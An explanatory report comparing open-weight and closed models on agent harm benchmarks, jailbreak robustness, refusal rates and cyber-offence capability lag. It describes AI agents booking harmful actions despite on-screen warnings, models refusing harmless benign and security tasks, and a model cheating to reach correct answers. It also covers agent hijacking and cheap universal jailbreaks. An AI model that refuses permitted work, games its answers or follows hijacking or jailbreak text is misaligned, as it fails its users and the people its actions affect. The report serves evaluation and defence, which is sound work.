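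Two people judged a sample of the tasks without knowing which versions were harmful. Neither would have carried out any of the dangerous versions as asked, and they would have completed the benign ones in 71 of 72 judgements. A careful assistant can therefore get these tasks right.

Zhou and colleagues sort their general-purpose models into an open-weight model, "flagship models" reached through an API, and proprietary models. Whether the results say anything about open-weight models depends on what the flagship group contains, and its members turn out to have public weights:

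- On Hugging Face, DeepSeek offers the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT licence. A second page from DeepSeek offers another build of the model, labelled 1017, on the same terms.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash in August, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists an MIT licence too.
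- Moonshot opened the weights of Kimi K3 about two weeks before Alibaba opened its largest Qwen model on 13 August, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*.
- Qwen3.8-Max is a partial case. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, reported Alibaba's promise to release its weights, and the company did so under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. But the cloud version adds features for commercial use, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

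The SEAM result for Qwen3.8-Max is best read as describing Alibaba's service rather than the published weights, because the agents in SEAM read screenshots and the page where Qwen publishes the weights lists the model for text generation only. With this exception, the less cautious models in SEAM are open-weight and the more cautious ones are closed, though developers may have run filters around the models that Zhou and colleagues reached through an API.

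The table shows the share of runs in which each agent caused the harm, first when nobody stated the danger and then when the user did. The last column shows the share of benign versions each agent completed.

| Model and reasoning setting | Weights | Harm, danger unstated | Harm, danger stated by user | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, none | Open (cloud version) | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
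| Qwen3.8-Max, high | Open (cloud version) | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, none | Open | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high | Open | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, none | Open | 70.9% | 16.9% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | Open | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, none | Open | 75.6% | 22.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, on | Open | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
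| GLM-5.3-Flash, high | Open | 44.9% | 6.4% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | Open | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low | Closed | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high | Closed | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, none | Closed | 0.7% | 0.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | Closed | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | Closed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The closed models did much less harm, but they also completed less of the benign work. Dividing each harm rate by the benign completion rate roughly adjusts for this. The adjusted rate is at most about 4% for the closed configurations and ranges from 19% to 92% for the open-weight ones, so the closed models' lower completion rate explains only a small part of the difference.

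The closed models' explanations support this. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped and named a risk in 90.3% of the dangerous runs and 16.0% of the benign ones, so it was responding to the danger. Stopping in benign runs is still a problem, and it resembles the refusals of harmless tasks that Yildirim recorded for earlier Claude models.

Harm rates also vary widely among the open-weight models. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through the problem in writing before it acts, lowered the harm rate of every model that Zhou and colleagues tested both ways. But with reasoning on, one of the two open-weight DeepSeek builds still did the harm in 51.9% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the other, so models with public weights evidently can differ widely in caution even when they come from the same company.

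### What changed when the user stated the danger

One sentence from the user removed most of the harm. Among the open-weight models with reasoning on, the rate fell from 17.5–51.9% to 1.1–6.4%. The closed models fell to zero, leaving a gap of a few percentage points. The open-weight models therefore have the knowledge that a pregnant woman should avoid very hot water, and they usually stop when someone spells the problem out.

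Where the warning appeared mattered much more than who gave it. Zhou and colleagues also put the same sentence in the colleague's email, which the agent read on screen. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then did the harm in 16.4% of runs, compared with 2.2% when the warning came in the user's instruction. When the user's instruction quoted the colleague's warning word for word, the rate was 1.9%.

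The biography experiment also put the added information in the user's message, which agents seem to attend to most. A fact about the user might have had less effect in a calendar or an old email than at the top of the prompt.

Stating the danger did not reduce harm for every open-weight model. Zhou and colleagues also tested two smaller models trained specifically to operate computers. OpenCUA-32B caused the harm in 82.2% of runs without the warning and 71.6% with it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed no reliable change. It completed only 60.0% of the benign tasks, so it avoided harm in some of the dangerous ones only because it failed to complete them.

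A general reminder reduced harm less than a specific warning did. Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screens for anything that made an action unsafe. This cut its harm rate by about 22 points with or without reasoning, but also lowered its success on benign tasks by 2.7 to 5.4 points. With reasoning on, it still caused the harm in 28.3% of runs.

### Carelessness or inability

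The open-weight models' SEAM results could reflect either a weakness in safety training, if the models recognize the danger and comply anyway, or a limit on capability, if they fail to connect the facts.

Some of the evidence points to the first. The general-purpose open-weight agents opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs. Zhou and colleagues also showed the same pages to the two DeepSeek builds and GLM-5.3-Flash with reasoning on, and asked whether to proceed. The models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the dangerous tasks and only 9% to 15% of the benign ones. More than four-fifths of the harms they committed were ones they had flagged when asked. In most of its harmful runs, the 1017 build wrote down the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the booking.

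In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. By then, the agent had often lost track of what it had read. It answered "stop" in only 2% to 14% of dangerous tasks when it had read the decisive fact several screens earlier, in the email, compared with 29% to 45% when the fact was on the current page.

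The second experiment replaced the safety facts with ordinary limits, such as a cap on the price of a booking. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning, a worse result than on the safety versions. Much of the model's trouble in SEAM therefore seems to come from a general difficulty carrying facts from one screen to the next, and it handles safety facts somewhat better than others.

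Claude and GPT may be more careful than the open-weight models, or they may be better at keeping several facts in view. Zhou and colleagues did not give the price test to any closed model, so SEAM's results do not yet show how much each contributes. The two groups also ran under different conditions. A co-author tested the closed models on a different virtual-machine system, Opus 5.5 ran only at low reasoning effort, and two of the open-weight developers are represented by their lighter "Flash" models. None of this is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3.6% and 37.8%, but it means the gap cannot be treated as a measure of willingness alone.

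## Public comparisons of refusals and safeguards

Government institutes, nonprofits and companies have also compared what open-weight and closed models refuse, and their results from September 2025 to December 2026 do not all agree. The evaluators asked the models for different kinds of help. Some ran the weights alone, while others tested a product with its filters on. Several evaluators also have a stake in the outcome.

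### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported that a DeepSeek model under a jailbreak complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Yildirim later found that DeepSeek 3.2 stopped refusing altogether under a jailbreak.

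According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", though cost and adoption are not safety properties. CAISI is a US agency assessing a Chinese competitor's products, and its choice of questions reflects this even where its measurements are sound.

By the following summer, the best Chinese open-weight model was refusing much more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, describes that model's safeguards as "mixed". CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. It tested the closed models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, as released to the public, with their providers' system-level safeguards switched on. The measured gap therefore applies to someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately. CAISI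 did not test Z.ai's own service and warns that results there might differ.

For the cybersecurity test, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried each one directly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a user who got past a refusal might have gained little. The sample is small enough that each request moves the score by more than three percentage points, but compliance near DeepSeek's earlier 94% would still have been obvious.

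GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but "at a much higher rate than tested US models", and in more detail. CAISI graded whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of how readily the model answers, but only weak evidence of how useful its answers would be to someone planning harm.

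CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent will read. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A finding this favourable to a Chinese model suggests that CAISI's position did not determine its results.

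The closed models in CAISI's comparison were American, and the open-weight models it names in these tests, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, are Chinese. Without an American open-weight model, the results cannot separate the effect of publishing weights from differences between American and Chinese developers' practices.

### Requests that resemble ordinary security work

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Security teams write them to show that a flaw is dangerous, and attackers write them to break in. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which an agent builds an exploit for a known flaw, with up to 300 messages per task, and the model never refused. It had refused most of the openly malicious requests, so its refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the request sounds malicious.

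The closed models' trained refusals may be no better at stopping this kind of work. CAISI measured capability using versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview that had model-level safeguards but no system-level ones. All three got further than GLM-5.2 on the full exploit benchmark, so refusal training alone was not enough to stop them. Filters probably provide much of the protection on such tasks in the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

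SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. (Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.) Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it.

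SaferAI's cybersecurity results are compatible with CAISI's, because GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests and accepted technical tasks. The biology results are harder to reconcile, since GLM-5.2 declined at least some of CAISI's questions and none of SaferAI's. The two evaluators used different questions, and there is less reason to refuse a dual-use task than an openly sensitive question. SaferAI also has a position on the policy question, and its head, Henry Papadatos, told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework and did not answer TechCrunch's questions, so the company's own account of the model's safeguards is missing.

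UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. K3 was still available only as a service, so unless the evaluators had special access, Moonshot could have filtered these requests and either chose not to or had filters that let them through.

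The joint assessment gives no refusal rates for closed models to compare with K3's. Its purpose was to measure capability, and the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off. It provides evidence about K3's safeguards, but not about the size of the gap between K3 and closed models.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at hacking, and the company acknowledged the danger. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of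 exploiting security flaws.

On 29 September, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded Claude models". They conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", but note that defenders can also benefit from its abilities.

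Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it was testing its own product against a rival's. Even without bias, it had an advantage, because its staff had the chance to block attacks they knew about in Claude, whereas Z.ai could not prepare for tests it had not seen. The zero for Claude shows that it resisted these attacks, but an outside team using different methods might get a different result.

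Other evaluators have confirmed part of Anthropic's case. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment by CAISI that also rated GLM-5.3 as highly capable. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is neither American nor a competitor, got working exploits from the model in its own tests. These results support the claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous when skilled people use it, but they don't measure how often its safeguards fail under attack. The figures of 64% to 100% come from Anthropic alone.

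Those figures also seem to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, which might have weakened its refusals. But the two teams used different attacks and tasks, so it isn't clear that the safeguards got worse between versions. Even GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development without a jailbreak.

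### Open-weight models that refuse and closed models that don't

The comparisons so far set a few Chinese open-weight models against Claude and GPT. Evaluators who tested a wider range of models found large differences among open-weight models and among closed ones.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each answer was a response to a single question, with no jailbreak or follow-up. Around a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

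Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that the main divide was not between open and closed models. The sample included only four closed models, which is too few to establish this, and two of the open-weight entries were copies without their safety training, which the organisation included as a worst case. The sample also mixed large flagship models with models of 7 billion parameters, and a small model may give little help because of its limited knowledge.

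Models in the pilot refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. A method that only searches for refusal phrases could count these answers as safe. Refusals were concentrated on the most familiar dangers. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and operational security. Compliance with the same technical request ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the user's stated purpose.

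Tech Against Terrorism advocates safety benchmarks built by specialists in particular harms, so it has a reason to stress how much existing safeguards miss. It has no obvious interest in whether open or closed models perform better.

The range among open-weight models is clearest in a ranking from 3 December 2026 by Arena, a company that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Arena picked 735 requests from 180,000 conversations between real users and AI models. The requests were about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and all were ones a model should refuse. Arena gave each request five times to fifteen open-weight models, which ran as agents in an environment without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the agents had helped.

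凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the agents complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, an American model from Thinking Machines Lab, complied in 3.6%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%, about twelve times as often as Inkling, so a single figure for open-weight models would hide most of the variation.

Two of these results contrast with earlier ones. MiniMax was among the safest developers in the terrorism pilot but last in Arena's ranking. The pilot tested written answers about terrorism, while Arena tested agents on mostly different crimes, possibly with a different MiniMax model, so a good record on one kind of harm may not carry over to another. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused most of Arena's requests, while its predecessor K3 went ahead with offensive operations for AISI and CAISI. Moonshot may have improved the safeguards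 between versions, but the requests also differed in kind, and only a test of both models on the same tasks would show whether it did.

Arena's repeated runs show how much depends on persistence. The share of requests with which a model complied at least once in five tries was 28.8% on average and 68.3% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. If each of MiniMax's runs had been an independent event with a 44.2% chance of compliance, the five-try figure would have been about 95%:

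1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95

The actual figure is much lower, so MiniMax must have consistently refused some requests and accepted others. Trying again still helps a malicious user, but less than expected from the single-run rate.

Agents that began by calling a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, while those that first replied in text complied in 2.1%. A model that is going to refuse will naturally start with text, so this doesn't prove that writing first makes a model safer. In 29.5% of cases, an agent used a tool at least once before refusing. As with AgentHarm's late refusals, recording only the final answer would miss this tool use.

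Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models the same way. The ranking shows that some open-weight models refuse most harmful requests without an external filter, but it does not yet compare them with Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Closed models also differ in how well their safeguards work. In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four of them under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in the two weaker models. Their developers can still block these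 jailbreaks, but there is no protection from them until they do.

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it was 5.7% and 6.2%, so even two of the latest closed models differ by a factor of two to four.

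In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open models, at 11.4%. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also reports that open models did worst in the tracker. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards need testing, though this would apply to both open and closed models. The tracker also measures other behaviour, such as agents cheating on ordinary tasks, so its overall results for open models reflect more than their refusals.

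### How harmless requests change the ranking

A model can score well on any of these tests by refusing too much. Opus 4.7's refusals, which would frustrate an attacker, also stopped the safety group SaferAI from completing its evaluation. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help investigate its break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one such attack can stop many more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because attackers change their methods faster than an organisation such as a hospital can respond.

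Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), most of them at Gray Swan, measured both kinds of error in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. They tested eight models from American companies on 20 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit flaws in websites. One of the models, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B, was open-weight. Each model attempted each task five times.

In the harmless version, the agent faced a bare practice page with a real website's address and was expected to do the task. In the realistic version, Jones and colleagues inserted flawed pages into copies of working sites from government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. They argue that an agent should always refuse to attack such sites, because it cannot verify that the user has permission and the potential harm is severe.

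For the harmless version they also calculated a utility score, which resembles the formula for the harm score but rewards useful work:

utility = success rate × (1 − refusal rate)

The success rate comes from the same practice pages without the real address, where models had no reason to refuse.

| Model | Weights | Refused harmless tasks | Utility | Refused realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
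| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 13% | 74% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Open | 3% | 2% | 5% or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 99% | 0% | 5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | Closed | 100% | 0% | 21% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all the harmless tasks and none of the realistic ones, which was wrong in both cases. It was reacting to the address on the page and had not worked out what the page was, so a test using only the harmless version would have made it look like one of the most cautious models available. Jones and colleagues found only 18 runs out of 800 in which an agent examined the realistic site and then refused.

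Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first for utility because it rarely refused and usually succeeded. It also hardly ever refused the realistic tasks, and Jones and colleagues treat its low refusal rate as a risk as well as a benefit. Nemotron refused even less, but its utility was only 2% because it lacked the general skill to work as an agent. Its low refusal rate therefore did little to help legitimate users, and would have done little to help attackers in this test.

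The zeros for the Claude models seem to differ from Yildirim's results because the tasks were different. Opus 4.5 refused nearly all of AgentHarm's openly malicious tasks but none of these, which sound like requests for professional security testing. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in CAISI's tests. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests evidently predicts little about refusals of technical ones, for a closed model as well as an open-weight one. All the models that Jones and colleagues tested predate the late-2026 frontier, and Opus 4.7's more consistent refusals in SaferAI's test suggest that Anthropic has since made its safeguards against hacking stricter.

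Artificial Analysis, which also publishes the capability index discussed earlier, introduced a Safety Index for 56 models in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. To account for over-refusal, the score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers, with more weight on the first. A model that refused everything would come first in a ranking by refusals alone, but not in this one. How far a cautious model drops depends on the weighting, which is a judgement about how many harmless requests can go unanswered to prevent one harm.

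The index tests closed models through their developers' interfaces. It runs open-weight models locally without safety filters, because a determined attacker would do the same. This is close to CAISI's set-up, and it means that closed models' scores include protections that an attacker could remove from an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface. If most of a closed model's refusals come from the interface, its training may be no stricter than that of an open-weight model with a lower score. Either kind of refusal stops an ordinary attacker, so the distinction matters less to them.

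Companies with a stake in the ranking helped shape it. Microsoft and Nvidia, which releases open-weight models, helped Artificial Analysis draw up the list of risks behind the index, and industry partners identified which harms concerned them most. The index begins with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This makes the grading harder to dispute, but it also leaves out the dual-use tasks on which GLM-5.2 and the closed models differed most, so a model could do well on the index and still help build an exploit for anyone who asks.

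## How capability is estimated apart from refusals

When a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell what it could have done, as SaferAI found with Claude Opus 4.7. To compare capability, they have to get the models to attempt the tasks, and then they need a common measure for models that were released months apart and evaluated on different tests.

### Getting a model to try

The most direct method is to run a closed model without the filters around it. This requires the provider's cooperation, because the filters run on the provider's computers. CAISI tested closed models this way in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The models still had their trained refusals, so their scores are lower limits on what they can do.

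Evaluators can also replace the harmful task with a proxy that needs similar knowledge or skill but gives the model little reason to refuse. AgentHarm's benign tasks are proxies. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. CAISI built a benchmark from 285 difficult challenges. For science, CAISI uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong.

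A proxy test is more useful the more closely it resembles the real task. A model that knows graduate biology might still be unable to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, so a high exam score can overstate the danger. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails the exam probably lacks some of the knowledge the harmful task requires.

A developer can also estimate the worst case for an open-weight model before release, assuming that someone will eventually remove the safeguards. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025 by training copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then comparing them with other models. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, which the company had rated below "High" in both fields on the scale it uses to decide which models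 are dangerous. The paper also found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Such a test is directly relevant to the decision to release the weights, but it estimates the model's maximum capability only under the methods the developer tried. Someone with better methods or tools could later exceed that estimate. OpenAI was also testing its own model, which it wanted to release. The comparison with o3 is out of date. It showed that gpt-oss was behind the closed models of August 2025, which are now far behind the frontier.

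### One scale for models and tasks

Raw scores from different tests are hard to combine, since 30% on a hard test can take more skill than 80% on an easy one. To address this, CAISI uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from one set of exam results. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

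The method gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. In the units of CAISI's published charts, the relation between them is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Only the differences between these numbers are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

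The 400 in the formula is easiest to understand through odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds by ten, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. An advantage of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. A model with a 50% chance has odds of 1, so with 200 points more its odds would be 3.16:

3.16 / (3.16 + 1) ≈ 0.76

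In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, a gap of 199 points. With that gap, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. GPT-5.5, at 1,260 points, should succeed about 93% of the time.

The same 200 points would raise a 10% chance to 26%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Models with very different abilities can therefore get similar scores on easy benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%.

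Evaluators can also use the method to estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of the capture-the-flag benchmark and used the model's estimated ability to calculate a score of 32% for the full benchmark.

Giving each model a single number assumes that a model better at one task is better at all of them, which is only roughly true. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on ExploitBench, at 38.1% and 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 was 22 points ahead on capture-the-flag. In the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but was well behind it in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Its overall deficit of 199 points reflects CAISI's choice to weight five subjects equally, and an evaluator who gave mathematics most of the weight would have found a smaller deficit.

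The published margins of error cover chance variation in the results, but not the effect of choosing a different set of tests. DeepSeek's 800 points have a margin of 28 either way, enough to move a 50% chance to 46% or 54%.

### Turning scores into months

The capability lag is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that scores about the same. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag in cybersecurity was about four months.

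AISI used this method in July 2026 and found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table compares these results with CAISI's. CAISI identified the matching closed models in its evaluation of GLM-5.2, and the lags are the differences between the release dates.

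| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
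| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest suit technical beginners, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at every level of difficulty. In the simulated networks, an agent must plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

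GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on this network up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The longer lag on networks is weaker evidence than the result on short tasks because AISI has far fewer networks than tasks.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 later in July, it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

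These results show that a short lag does not mean a small difference in ability, because a model can match February's closed models and still be far below April's. In July, GLM-5.2 was four months behind by the matching method, yet its ExploitBench score was well under half that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

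The matching method is also coarse. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a slightly lower score could change GLM-5.2's closest Claude match from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 and add three months to its lag. CAISI also compares trend lines fitted to the best models from each country, and found that American models led Chinese ones by roughly eight months. This gap between countries matches the gap between closed and open-weight models only as long as the best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are open-weight.

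### GLM-5.3 and the later estimates

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and it repeated much of the April jump in one skill. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that it built full working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test does not show that either model was better. Anthropic has an interest in how people read this result because it cites the spread of such abilities as a reason to restrict access to its own model. But Anthropic also sells closed models, so it gains little commercially from reporting that a free model nearly equals its own.

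CAISI's September assessment estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's comparison suggests a similar gap. Mythos Preview preceded GLM-5.3's launch by about four months and the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about five.

Z.ai's own scores show how much the lag can vary between two related skills. On 14 August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters the company's scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, the closed model Anthropic had launched in June. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, the scores were 54.4% and 78.0%. CyberGym alone would suggest a lag of about two months, but the ExploitBench scores suggest a longer one,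 because GLM-5.3 was still well short of the June model.

Longer attacks were again harder. In October the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios, each requiring several dependent stages of an attack on a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne compares this with the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the comparison supports a large gap but doesn't establish its exact size.

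Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Pogorelec. GLM-5.3 came out eight months later. Irregular did not match the two models by score, so the eight-month gap is not an estimate of the lag, but it is compatible with AISI's finding that open-weight models trail further on long attacks than on short tasks.

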